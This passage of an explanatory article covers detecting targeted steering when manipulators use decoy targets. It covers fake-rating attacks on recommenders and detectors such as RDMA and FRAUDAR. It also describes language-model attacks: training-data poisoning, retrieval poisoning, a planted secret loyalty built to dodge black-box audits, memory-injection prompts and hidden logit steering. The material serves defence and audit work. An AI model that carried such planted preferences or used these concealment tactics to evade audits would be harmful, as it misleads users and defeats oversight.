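# Detecting targeted steering of AI outputs when attackers use decoy targets

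## What targeted steering and decoy targets are

Targeted steering is the deliberate manipulation of an automated system's outputs for or against a particular view or entity, such as a product, company, country or politician. The system may be a recommender (software that chooses which products, films or posts each user sees), a search engine, or a language model such as those behind chatbots. A manipulator usually wants to promote or harm one thing, the true target, and often has good reason to hide it. One way to do so is to act on other things as well, which are called decoy targets.

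Suppose a seller wants an online shop to recommend a particular kettle. The shop's recommender works from star ratings: when many customers who liked a certain toaster also gave the kettle five stars, it shows the kettle to other people who liked the toaster. The seller controls 200 fake accounts. If all 200 rated only the kettle, the shop's fraud team could identify both the fraud and its beneficiary from that pattern. So the seller spreads the activity over twenty products. Every account gives five stars to the kettle and to four products in which the seller has no stake: a desk lamp, a yoga mat, a phone case and a garlic press. The accounts give fourteen well-known products ratings close to their existing averages. The last product is a near-identical kettle from the same factory under another brand name, which the accounts rate as ordinary customers do.

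### Three kinds of decoy

The fourteen well-known products are camouflage, meaning ordinary-looking activity on honest items that makes a fake account or document look normal. *Social Fraud Detection Review* (2021) defines camouflage as fraudsters writing genuine reviews to escape detection. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists randomly chosen "filler" items, used to obscure the profile, among the usual parts of a fake rating profile. With a language model, the attacker more often has to make a document or data set look normal than an account. Someone who wants a model to praise the kettle could upload a thousand sound cooking answers to a public training set, along with ten more that mention the kettle.

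The lamp, the yoga mat, the phone case and the garlic press are false targets, given the same promotion as the kettle so that investigators settle on one of them or cannot choose. A manipulator could do the same with a language model by training it to favour an airline and a lamp maker along with the kettle brand. An auditor who found the airline first might report it and stop looking. This is an inference from the recommender case. Few published experiments on language models involve planting several preferences at once, so it is mostly untested how well false targets would mislead a model audit.

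The twin kettle is a matched non-target, an entity that resembles the true target but on which the system behaves normally. An investigator who suspects that the shop favours this factory's kettles will check the twin and find nothing odd, and may then drop the idea. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this directly in language models. They trained models to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician and to refuse the same kind of request when it favoured a similar politician. When they left the refusals out of the training data, the loyalty spread to other politicians of a similar type. This spread, called spillover, gives an auditor more places to find the problem.

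A manipulator uses a decoy target for concealment, which differs from two other common uses of the word "decoy". In research on consumer choice, the decoy effect occurs when an inferior option makes another look better. If the shop lists a smaller kettle at almost the same price, more people may buy the larger one, but the smaller kettle hides nothing. In computer security, a decoy is often a honeypot, which is bait set by the defender. For example, the shop could list a product that does not exist and watch which accounts praise it.

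### What detection can establish

Detecting whether anyone has tampered with the system, identifying the true target, and finding out who did it are separate problems. A method that works well for one may be useless for another.

Neural Cleanse, a detector for image classifiers, treats whether a model has been tampered with and which target the attacker chose as separate questions. It looks for a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model and that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, switches on. A small white square in the corner of a picture, for example, might make the classifier assign any picture to one chosen label. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method as computing, for each label, the smallest change that would make the classifier assign that label to pictures of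 every other kind. This change is smaller for the backdoor's label than for other labels because the trigger acts as a shortcut. The method then takes the label with the smallest change, measures how far that change lies from the median, and divides by the typical distance from the median (the median absolute deviation, scaled by a constant of 1.4826). If the result is above 2, the model is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor, and the method reports that label as the target.

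The second answer depends on one label standing out. If the attacker built shortcuts to five labels, the method might still detect the manipulation, but the label with the smallest change might not be the attacker's real target.

The kettle seller's decoys likewise make it harder to identify the real target. A fraud team that has identified all 200 accounts still faces five products with identical promotion, and a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. But the decoys also make the tampering easier to detect. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon products whose sellers buy fake reviews share reviewers far more than other products do, because the sellers all draw on the same fairly small pool of people willing to write them. This overlap helps reveal which products have fake reviews. In the invented shop,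 a kettle promoted alone would share its fake reviewers with no other product. Promoting five products creates ten pairs that share the same 200 reviewers, so each decoy the seller adds gives the fraud team more evidence of tampering.

But camouflage also makes it harder to tell whether tampering occurred at all. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) notes that links from fake accounts to normal items alter the structure on which many detectors rely. Large numbers of false targets can also spoil a test that looks for outliers. If five labels out of ten had shortcuts, they would lower the median, and none might look unusual. Statisticians call this masking, the hiding of one anomaly by other, larger ones. A matched non-target protects the true target only until somebody suspects it. After that, the contrast between two near-identical kettles, only one of which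 has a suspicious group of accounts promoting it, gives the fraud team very strong evidence.

Whoever benefits from targeted steering is not always responsible for it, even if they are the obvious suspect. Longreads' *Amazon frown* (2019) describes a seller hit with a "five-star bomb", a tactic that grew out of Amazon's crackdown on fake five-star reviews. Once fake praise brings punishment, a rival can use it to harm a competitor. The makers of the lamp and the yoga mat in the invented shop would be in the same position, with 200 fake admirers each and no part in the steering.

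### Where steering enters, and what an investigator can see

Ratings are the simplest point of entry. The shop can see who rated what, when, and how highly, while an outsider sees only the reviews the shop publishes. Even the published reviews can show signs of fakery. Kumar and Shah (2018) survey the research in *False Information on Web and Social Media* and report that fake reviews tend to be longer and more exaggerated than real ones and to arrive in short bursts.

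Ratings come from accounts, and one person or group often controls many of them. On a social network, customers may buy the accounts themselves as followers. An investigator can check an account's age, past activity and neighbours. According to Kumar and Shah's summary, the accounts behind fake reviews are typically fairly new, have few reviews, and belong to dense or overlapping networks. An attacker can easily fill in a thin history with camouflage, but it is harder to hide that the same accounts repeatedly appear together.

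Web pages matter because many AI systems look things up before they answer. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches relevant documents from a collection, which may be the open web, and passes them to the language model with the user's question. Someone who can get a page into the collection can influence the answer without changing the model, and may need only a few pages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. This kind of steering is comparatively easy to investigate because the pages are readable text and many systems cite them. An auditor who controls the collection can also remove a page and ask the question again.

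Attackers can also steer a model through its training data. A language model acquires most of its knowledge from a huge body of text, and developers then fine-tune it for particular jobs by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Poisoning can install a backdoor, but it can also work without a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed ten poisoned examples with a thousand clean ones and got models to include a chosen name or place in one type of writing task, while the average spillover on unrelated tasks stayed below 0.5%. An investigator who has the training set can read it or have another model read it, but most outsiders can examine only the finished model's behaviour.

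A manipulator may also alter the weights directly, or publish an already altered model for others to download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. They contain no sentence that names the kettle, but someone who has them can run the model without limit, examine its internal activity, and compare it with its base model, the trusted model it was derived from. An auditor without the weights can only perform a black-box audit, which means sending inputs and reading outputs.

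The last point where steering can enter is during use. A developer can place hidden instructions ahead of the user's message, and outsiders can sometimes plant instructions too. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies that told AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The prompts sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. This form of steering is among the easiest to inspect because the instruction appears in the text of the link and, if it worked, in the list of saved memories that most assistants let the user open. Security teams can search their own traffic for links to AI assistants that contain words like "remember" or "authoritative".

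Other run-time steering leaves no text at all. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing one, and the company that runs it can adjust those probabilities before the draw. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows that outputs alone then cannot reveal where a preference came from. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability that the unaltered model gives to the word *w*, and *Q*(*w*) the probability that the company would prefer, where *Q* may favour any words that *P* does not rule out entirely. Adding log(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)) to the model's score for each word turns *P* into *Q* exactly. Any given text is then as likely as it would be from a different model whose training had produced *Q*. A black-box audit could therefore show that the kettle gets too many recommendations, but not whether the cause lay in the training or in the serving software,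 which may be the work of different people. Camargo argues only that this is possible and offers no evidence that any major provider does it.

### How to score a detector

A detector can miss a real case or flag an innocent one, which is called a false positive. Recall is the share of real cases it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Improving one often worsens the other, as He and colleagues' results show. Their detector caught 80% of the products that had bought reviews when it used only the network of shared reviewers, but it wrongly flagged 16% of the comparison products. When it used only the words of the reviews, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 7%. Which version is better depends on whether the shop is more concerned about missing cheats or accusing honest sellers.

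Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real cases among everything examined. A little over a third of the products in that study had bought reviews. Suppose the network detector examines 1,000 products, of which 350 have bought reviews. It catches about 279 of them and wrongly flags about 105 of the other 650, so roughly 73% of its flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 had bought reviews, the same detector would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 158. Its recall would still be 80%, but its precision would fall to 9%.

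Lamerton and Roger saw a drop of this kind when they had a language model pick out poisoned training examples. Five of its seven most confident flags were correct when one example in eight was poisoned, compared with one of three when one in thirty-two was. The counts are tiny, but the drop is in the direction the arithmetic predicts. Audits of finished models also produce false positives, since a model that nobody has tampered with may still favor one kettle over another. An auditor therefore has to know how often an untouched model gives the same answer. This matters more when the list of possible targets runs to thousands of names, because every innocent name is another chance of a false alarm.

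## Fake ratings in recommender systems

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how a customer would rate a product. In the user-based version, the software compares the customer with every other user on the products both have rated. It keeps the most similar users, known as neighbours, and combines their ratings of the product, giving the closest neighbours the most weight. This method needs no information about the product, but it has to accept ratings from the public, so anyone who can open accounts can try to become a customer's neighbour.

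Researchers call this a shilling or profile injection attack, a profile being the full set of ratings from one account. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, describes the parts of a fake profile, using the scheme of Bamshad Mobasher and Robin Burke's group at DePaul University. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a "push" attack and the lowest in a "nuke" attack. The attacker picks selected items for a purpose, usually because they are popular with the customers the attacker wants to reach. Filler items, mostly picked at random, make up the rest of the ratings. All other items, normally nearly the whole catalogue, stay unrated, since real people rate only a small fraction of what is on offer.

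In this scheme, fifteen of the twenty products that the kettle seller's accounts rate are fillers: the fourteen well-known ones and the twin kettle. But the scheme has no separate category for the lamp, yoga mat, phone case and garlic press. *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems* (2014) defines the target part of a profile as one or more items that all get the same extreme rating, so a false target looks exactly like the true one. Selected items often get the top rating too, and Williams's detection features do not distinguish them from the target.

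### What the fillers achieve

A fake profile influences only the customers it resembles, and the main types of attack differ in how they create that resemblance. In a random attack, the filler ratings scatter around the average of the whole database. The attacker needs almost no knowledge, but the profile does not closely resemble most customers. In an average attack, each filler rating is close to that item's average, so the profile correlates with many customers. A bandwagon attack starts from random fillers and adds top ratings for a few bestsellers, because most customers will have rated at least some of them. A segment attack gives top ratings to products that one group of customers loves and the lowest rating to the fillers, so the profile looks like an extreme member of that group.

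Williams tested these attacks on MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, on a scale of one to five. When fake profiles equalled 5% of the user count, or about 47 accounts, the average attack raised the target's predicted rating by about 1.7 points and the random attack raised it by a little over 1.4. The dataset's average rating is 3.6, so either attack could move an ordinary film to or near the top of the scale. The bandwagon attack was nearly as effective as the average attack, though the attacker needed to know only the names of some box-office hits.

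For the segment attack, Williams used five horror films, including *Psycho* and *Jaws*, as the selected items. The attack had an unremarkable effect on users in general, but among people who had rated at least three of the five films highly, it had a larger effect than any other attack with profiles of that size. An investigator who checked what the system recommends to a typical customer could easily miss the attack.

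### A worked example

Suppose the kettle shop has four real customers and wants to predict how Mira will rate the kettle. The seller uses an average attack, in which each fake account gives every product except the kettle that product's average rating.

| | Toaster | Blender | Grill | Kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cora | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
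| Average of real customers | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Each fake account | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) to 1 (the same pattern of likes and dislikes). The calculation first subtracts each person's average rating over the shared products, which is 3 for everyone here. Mira's ratings become +2, −2 and 0, and Ben's become +1, −1 and 0. The pattern is the same, so their correlation is 1. Cora's correlation with Mira is 0.5 and Dev's is 0. Williams's recommender drops neighbours whose correlation is below 0.1, which removes Dev.

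The prediction is Mira's average plus the average, weighted by correlation, of how far each neighbour's kettle rating is from that neighbour's own average. Ben and Cora both rated the kettle one point below their averages, so the prediction is 3 + (1 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1)) / 1.5 = 2. If three fake accounts are added, each with a correlation of 1 with Mira and a kettle rating two points above its own average, the prediction becomes 3 + (−1 − 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4.5 = 4, and the shop starts recommending a kettle that Mira would probably dislike.

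If the seller had chosen the filler ratings at random, the three other products might have received 3, 4 and 2. That profile would have a correlation of −0.5 with Mira's ratings, so the recommender would ignore it.

The same arithmetic shows how false targets can weaken an attack. If the fake accounts also gave the blender five stars, their correlation with Mira would again fall to −0.5 and they would lose all influence over her. Giving five stars to a yoga mat she has never rated would not change the correlation, because the comparison uses only products that both have rated. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) describes a related problem with using the same accounts to promote one book and harm its rivals. Fans of the genre like some of those rivals, so the fake profiles stop resembling the readers the attacker wants to reach. The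 false targets that weaken the attack least are therefore obscure products that few customers have rated.

### Examining profiles one at a time

Obscure false targets are risky for the attacker, though, because of how the best-known detection measure works. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), which Chirita and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how far an account's ratings lie from the average and gives more weight to rarely rated items:

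RDMA = (1/*N*) × Σ |*r*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| / *n*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of items the account has rated, *r*ᵢ is its rating of item *i*, *m*ᵢ is that item's average rating, and *n*ᵢ is how many ratings the item has received. An account with a high value is suspicious.

Suppose a profile of 20 ratings gives five stars to a target that has 20 ratings and an average of 3. The target adds 0.1 (its deviation of 2 divided by its 20 ratings) to the sum that RDMA averages over the profile. If the other 19 items are fillers with ten ratings each, and the profile is one point off the average on each, the RDMA is 0.1. Using fillers with 400 ratings each as camouflage lowers it to about 0.007, which almost erases the signal. Replacing four of those popular fillers with false targets that have the same rating count, average and five-star rating as the true target raises it to about 0.027.

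Chirita and colleagues' other measure, degree of similarity (DegSim), is an account's average correlation with its *k* nearest neighbours. Researchers disagree about which values are suspicious. Williams expects fake profiles to score high, because accounts built from one template resemble each other. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, expect them to score low in random and average attacks, because randomly chosen fillers match nobody's taste. Both can be right, since Williams found that the measure's usefulness changed with the type of attack, the number of fillers and the number of neighbours. With *k* set to 450, about half the users, it did badly on profiles of ordinary length, so Williams added a second version that used the two nearest neighbours and discounted those with few shared ratings. A detector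 with a fixed DegSim threshold is vulnerable because the attacker chooses the fillers.

Williams also built features to identify which item a profile is promoting. For one, Williams assumed an average attack. Each five-star item in the profile is removed in turn, and the average squared distance between the remaining ratings and their items' averages is calculated. The suspected target is the item whose removal makes that figure smallest. Another feature, target focus, is the number of times an item is the suspected target divided by the total number of suspected targets across all profiles. One customer may love an unpopular film, but hundreds of profiles with the same suspected target are unlikely to be a coincidence. A third feature is the difference between the average rating of a profile's top-rated items and the average of its other ratings. This was the most informative single feature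 for detecting segment attacks, which use only the highest and lowest ratings.

Williams trained a classifier on fifteen such features, using half of the MovieLens data with fake profiles added, and tested it on the other half. It easily caught random and bandwagon attacks even when the profiles were short, but had more trouble with short profiles from average and segment attacks. It wrongly rejected about 3% of genuine users, which raised the average error of the recommendations only from 0.774 to 0.777 stars.

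When Williams disguised the fillers, either by adding random noise to their ratings or by shifting all of a profile's filler ratings up or down together, the share of short average-attack profiles that the classifier caught fell by more than 37%. Without a detector, the disguised attacks moved the target's rating almost as far as the originals. Lowering the rating that fake profiles gave the target from five to four barely affected detection of these attacks, so the classifier depended heavily on the fillers.

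### Looking for accounts that move together

Such a classifier needs examples of known attacks. Mehta and Nejdl developed an alternative that does not. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The motive, given in an earlier paper by Mehta, *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007), was that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data.

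The method treats each user as a variable and calculates the covariance between every pair of users. Real customers share tastes with many others, so they tend to have more weight in the leading components, which capture the main patterns in the ratings. Fake profiles correlate closely with one another but have little covariance with everyone else. The detector ranks users by their weight in these components and treats those with the least as suspects. The investigator needs some idea of how many fakes there are to decide where to cut off the ranking. *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* (2024) adds that the technique cannot handle missing values. Most cells in rating data are empty, so the investigator must also decide how to fill them.

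The method also assumes that fake profiles look alike. But at the ACM RecSys conference in 2009, Cheng and Hurley described attack profiles with little similarity to one another, which an attacker could easily hide from this detector while keeping their effect. They designed the attack for recommenders that first sort users into clusters.

Hurley, Cheng and Zhang presented a more general approach at the same conference. Zhou and colleagues report that its detectors are based on Neyman-Pearson theory, in which a test compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that a profile is genuine and that it is fake. Under such a test, fillers drawn evenly from the whole catalogue suggest that a profile is fake, since real customers mostly rate popular items. An attacker who draws fillers in proportion to their popularity removes that difference, so the test has to rely on any others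 that remain.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments show how much the fillers can affect detection. As a baseline for their own method, they tested an earlier detector based on singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. When each fake profile contained 500 ratings, the earlier detector caught 93% of 100 fake accounts with random fillers but none of the average-attack profiles. It never caught more than about 14% of the average-attack profiles at any length.

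### Several targets at once

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of products that the 100 accounts promoted, again with random fillers. The earlier detector caught 97% of the fake accounts with one target, 98% with five, 92% with ten and 65% with twenty. Detection did not fall with five targets, so the kettle seller's four false targets would probably have made no difference to a detector of this kind, although the experiment did not include average-attack fillers.

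Target item analysis, the method Zhou and colleagues proposed, caught every fake account in that test, even with twenty targets. It first uses RDMA and DegSim with generous thresholds to collect a pool of suspicious accounts, including many innocent ones. It then counts the top ratings each product received within the pool. If the product with the most has more than six, the method treats it as a target, marks every account in the pool that gave it the top rating as fake, and removes those accounts. It repeats the count until no product has more than six.

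This method catches the fake accounts, but it can easily identify the wrong product as the beneficiary. Suppose the pool contains all 200 of the seller's accounts and a few real customers, and the phone case has 203 top ratings there while the kettle has 201. The method picks the phone case and removes all 200 accounts. The kettle's count then falls to one, so the search stops without flagging the kettle as a target. Zhou and colleagues' detection rates count fake accounts, so they do not show how often the method identified the right product. An investigator can partly fix this by listing every product that received top ratings from the removed accounts, but that list would include all four false targets as well as the kettle.

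The formula for Williams's single-target feature gives it a similar weakness. Removing a five-star item reduces the leftover distance most when that item has the lowest average rating. If an attacker adds a false target with a lower average than the true one, the feature will tend to select the false target in every fake profile. False targets also make the profile less suspicious by raising the distance the feature measures. If the fifteen fillers each lie half a star from their averages, the mean squared distance is 0.25. Adding four false targets that average three stars and get five raises it to about 1.04, closer to that of a person with real likes and dislikes. Williams attacked each film separately and so did not test this.

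The selected items may be a better clue to the true target. A seller who wants to reach people who buy kitchen equipment has to rate kitchen equipment highly, so the kettle is more likely to be the true target than the yoga mat. This is an inference from how segment attacks work, and it would fail if the attacker chose all the false targets from the kitchen department.

### Examining items instead of accounts

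Target item analysis still depends on profile measures, because it can count only the fake accounts that those measures put in the pool. Zhou and colleagues attribute the few fakes their method missed to this first step. Their version for bandwagon and segment attacks caught nearly all fakes on four film datasets once the fillers covered about 4% of the catalogue, but did worse below 3%. In MovieLens 100K, 4% is about 67 films. The kettle seller's accounts rate twenty products each, which in a shop with thousands of products is far below the range where the method worked well.

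Other detectors look for suspicious films rather than suspicious accounts. Williams adapted the control chart, a tool that factories use to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. The method groups films with a similar number of ratings and a similar average, then flags any film whose average falls outside the normal range for its group, roughly three standard errors either side of the group's mean. When fake profiles equalled 3% of users, the chart caught every promoted film among those with few ratings, and every one with a moderate number of ratings and a low average. When there were few fake profiles, it did poorly on films that already had high averages and at least a moderate number of ratings, because a few more ratings of five barely change those averages.

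Camouflage has little effect on such a chart, because filler ratings close to an item's average barely change it. False targets do not hide the true one either, because the chart tests each product separately. This holds only if the limits come from clean data; otherwise enough attacked items could widen them, an example of masking. The attacker can still exploit the chart's uneven sensitivity. If the true target is a popular product with good ratings and the false targets are obscure, the chart may flag only the false ones. However, the seller gains less from this, because the rating of such a product is also the hardest to raise.

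Williams also split seven months of MovieLens ratings into three-day intervals and compared each film's average in an interval with its earlier history. This can show when an attack took place as well as which item it favoured, and investigators could use the dates to narrow the search for the accounts involved. However, the method raised more false alarms than the control chart, and an attacker could try to avoid detection by spreading the fake ratings over a longer period.

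All these figures come from simulated attacks on film ratings that the researchers assumed to be clean, and the detectors were often tested on the types of attack they were designed to catch. In a test on MovieLens 100K without any attack, the version of Zhou and colleagues' method for random and average attacks flagged three of the 943 genuine users, and the version for bandwagon and segment attacks flagged fifteen. At the same rates, the two versions would wrongly flag about 3,000 and 16,000 customers in a shop with a million customers and no fraud.

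### Language models on either side

The fake profiles in these experiments came from statistical formulas, and language models could produce better ones. *Multi-criteria group shilling attacks* (2025) still describes the average attack as difficult because of the knowledge it requires. A language model trained on years of public reviews could probably estimate how people rate well-known products without access to the shop's data. It could also invent 200 customers with different but coherent tastes, such as a keen baker who hates gadgets. Their profiles would use popular fillers and differ from one another, which would weaken RDMA and principal component analysis. All the accounts would still have to rate the kettle highly, so detectors that look for ratings concentrated on one item should stay effective longer than those that look for unusual tastes. These predictions are based on how the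 detectors work, and experiments would have to confirm them.

A recommender built on a language model is harder to check, because it may read product descriptions and written reviews as well as ratings. Burke and colleagues warned in 2005 that recommenders that rely on information about items are open to misleading keywords and descriptions, much like search engines. They suggested combining several kinds of data, so that an attacker who corrupts one does not control the result. Target item analysis and control charts can still examine the ratings a language-model recommender uses, but they would not detect an attack in which the seller changed only a product's description.

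An auditor who can edit the system's inputs could swap the descriptions of the kettle and its near-identical twin, keep the ratings unchanged, and see whether the recommendation follows the description. If it does, the wording is the cause, though the auditor would still have to decide whether it is manipulation or ordinary advertising. The twin is useful for this test only if the seller hasn't altered its description. Decoy targets would add work because the auditor would have to repeat the swap for every suspected product.

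## Purchased followers and purchased reviews

The kettle seller can buy reviews instead of creating 200 fake accounts. Vendors sell followers, likes and reviews by the hundred and use the same accounts for many clients, so the accounts that praise the kettle will also have praised other clients' products. Those products act as decoys, although nobody chose them for that purpose and the kettle seller pays nothing for them.

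### What purchased accounts also like

For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues bought fake likes to find out how such accounts behave. They set up thirteen Facebook pages as honeypots, all called "Virtual Electricity", with no posts or pictures and a description that asked people not to like them. They promoted five of the pages through Facebook's own adverts. For each of the other eight, they ordered 1,000 likes from one of four "like farms", at prices from $14.99 to $190. Real people had little reason to like these pages, so the researchers could treat most of the likes as fake. They also knew which pages they had paid each farm to promote, which an investigator normally has to guess.

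Two of the orders produced nothing. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, gives corrected totals of 4,453 likes from the other six orders and 1,769 from the adverts.

The researchers also counted the pages each account had liked. The median was 34 in a random sample of 2,000 Facebook users, but between 1,200 and 1,800 for five of the six farm orders that arrived. De Cristofaro and colleagues argued that farms probably reuse accounts for many jobs and also have them like normal pages as camouflage. Anyone examining one of these accounts would have more than a thousand pages to consider, with nothing to show which page owners had paid.

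The accounts that came through Facebook's adverts also looked unlike ordinary users, with medians of 600 to 1,000 liked pages. Farm accounts may click on adverts to make their activity more varied, though the researchers found no direct evidence that these accounts belonged to farms. If farms do this, a business that pays only for legitimate adverts can gain fake followers because a farm is disguising its accounts.

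The sixth order came from BoostLikes, the most expensive farm, whose accounts had a median of only 63 likes. They delivered their likes steadily over fifteen days, while the other farms delivered most of theirs in bursts of about two hours. The BoostLikes accounts also had many friends, often other BoostLikes accounts. A month after the campaigns, Facebook had closed one of the 621 BoostLikes accounts, compared with 73 accounts from the other three farms.

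Ikram and colleagues tested whether a standard method could separate farm accounts from ordinary ones. Their algorithm groups accounts and pages together, so accounts that like the same pages end up in the same group. Facebook's own tools at the time, CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, used similar grouping but also used the timing of likes, which the researchers did not have in enough detail. For each farm order, they mixed the farm's accounts with about 600 ordinary users and used the algorithm to split them into two groups. Precision was only 47% for BoostLikes, compared with between 86% and 98% for the other farms.

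That 47% is little better than flagging every account would have achieved, since farm accounts made up 46% of the sample. The algorithm flagged all 523 BoostLikes accounts as suspicious, but also 588 of the 606 ordinary users. Both kinds of account liked popular pages, such as *SpongeBob SquarePants* and the *Fast & Furious* films, and Ikram and colleagues concluded that the farm used these likes as camouflage. But BoostLikes accounts differed from the others in several ways, so the test does not show how much of the failure was due to the popular pages alone.

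The researchers had more success detecting farm accounts from their posts. These posts had 43% fewer words and a poorer vocabulary than other users' posts, and the farm accounts more often shared other people's material. A classifier that used such features reached at least 99% precision and 93% recall. A farm could now have a language model write its posts, which would probably make many of these features less useful.

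### How FRAUDAR scores a group

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detector whose score attackers cannot dilute with camouflage. It represents a shop as a graph, with a point for every account and product and a line, called an edge, from each account to each product it has reviewed. On Twitter, the edges join followers to the accounts they follow. A vendor's accounts and its clients' products form a block with unusually many edges between them. FRAUDAR looks for such blocks and ignores star ratings and text.

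For any set *S* of accounts and products, the score is

*g*(*S*) = *f*(*S*) / |*S*|

Here |*S*| is the number of accounts and products in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the total weight of the edges with both ends in the set. The formula can also add weight for accounts or products that look suspicious for other reasons, but the experiments did not use this option.

Dividing by the number of members avoids two problems. If the score were the total weight, the largest set would always score highest. If it were the share of possible edges that exist, a single account and the one product it reviewed would get a perfect score.

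An edge to a product with *d* reviews has a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5). With natural logarithms, that is 0.37 for a product with ten reviews and 0.14 for one with a thousand. Popular products attract many genuine reviews, and without this correction the densest part of the graph would often be a few popular products and their reviewers. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) give a second reason in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, the journal version of the paper. If a product has 100 reviews, all from the suspicious block, those reviews are more likely to have been bought than if the product has 1,000 reviews and only 100 come from the block.

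The weight has to fall slowly as popularity rises. If it were 1/*d*, a product with one review would contribute as much in total as a product with a thousand, and the detector would pick out stray single reviews.

### The search and its guarantee

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with all accounts and products and removes them one at a time, each time choosing the one whose edges have the smallest total weight. It recalculates the score of the remaining set after each removal. When nothing remains, it returns the highest-scoring set it found. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges.

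This shortcut can miss the best set, but the set it returns always has at least half the best possible score. Let *S*\* be the best set and *g*\* its score. Every member of *S*\* must have edges within the set worth at least *g*\*, because otherwise removing that member would raise the score. Just before the algorithm removes its first member of *S*\*, all of *S*\* is still there, so that member's edges are worth at least *g*\*. The algorithm always removes the member whose edges are worth least, so every other remaining member's edges are worth at least *g*\* too. Adding up these values counts each edge twice, once at each end, so the total edge weight is at least half of *g*\* times the number of remaining members. The score at that moment is then at least *g*\*/2.

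The journal version uses this result to show that FRAUDAR must return at least one fraudulent member if some set made up entirely of fraudulent accounts and products scores more than twice as high as any entirely honest set. This guarantee is modest because it does not limit how many honest members FRAUDAR also returns.

### Why camouflage cannot lower the block's score

Let *A* be the fake accounts and *B* the products they were hired to promote. The score of the block formed by *A* and *B* depends on its number of members, the edges between *A* and *B*, and the weights of those edges. A fake account may also review an honest product outside *B*.

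- The block has the same members as before.
- The new edge has one end outside the block, so it does not count towards the total, and all the old edges are still there.
- The weight of an old edge depends only on how many reviews its product has received, and no product in *B* has received a new one.

So the score stays exactly the same, however many honest products the fake accounts review.

The proof works because the weights depend on the products. If they depended on how many reviews an account had written, a vendor could shrink the weight of every fake review by having its accounts review hundreds of bestsellers. RDMA, the measure of rating deviation used to detect fake profiles, has this weakness because it averages over everything an account has rated.

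The theorem does not cover honest reviews of the promoted products, which would lower the weights. But a vendor cannot easily arrange such reviews, because it does not control honest customers.

### A small worked graph

Suppose a shop has four fake accounts, which all review the kettle, the lamp and the yoga mat. Six real customers all review the toaster, and three of them also review the blender. Each promoted product has four reviews, so each fake review weighs 1/log(9), or 0.455. The fraud block has 12 edges and 7 members, so its score is 12 × 0.455 / 7 = 0.78. Each fake account then reviews the toaster as camouflage.

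| Set | Score before camouflage | Score after camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone and everything | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Real customers, toaster, blender | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Fake accounts, kettle, lamp, yoga mat | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fake accounts, kettle, lamp, yoga mat, toaster | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Before the camouflage, the algorithm first removes the three customers who reviewed only the toaster, because their edges are worth only 0.42 each. After five more removals, only the fraud block is left, and its score of 0.78 is the highest in the run.

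After the camouflage, the fraud block still scores 0.78, as the theorem requires. But adding the toaster to the block now raises the score to 0.87, so FRAUDAR returns the three promoted products and the toaster, which is innocent. It still catches all four fake accounts and no real customers.

Whether this happens depends on how popular the product is and how many fake accounts review it. If the toaster had 1,000 reviews, its four fake ones would be worth only 0.58 together, and including the toaster would lower the block's score slightly. The kettle seller has 200 accounts that all rate the same fourteen well-known products. Even if one of those products had 10,000 reviews, its 200 fake ones would be worth about 22 together. The 200 accounts and the five promoted products score only about 0.9 on their own, assuming nobody else has reviewed the promoted products. FRAUDAR would therefore include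 all fourteen.

An investigator could rule out most of the products that the suspicious accounts reviewed by checking what share of each product's reviews came from those accounts. The share would be 2% for the product with 10,000 reviews and nearly 100% for an obscure kettle. This check would not distinguish the kettle from the lamp or the yoga mat, because the false targets have the same pattern of reviews as the true one.

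False targets make the fraud easier to find. If the 200 accounts had reviewed only the kettle, their block would score 0.19. Reviewing the other four promoted products as well raises the score to 0.92.

### Tests on Amazon and Twitter data

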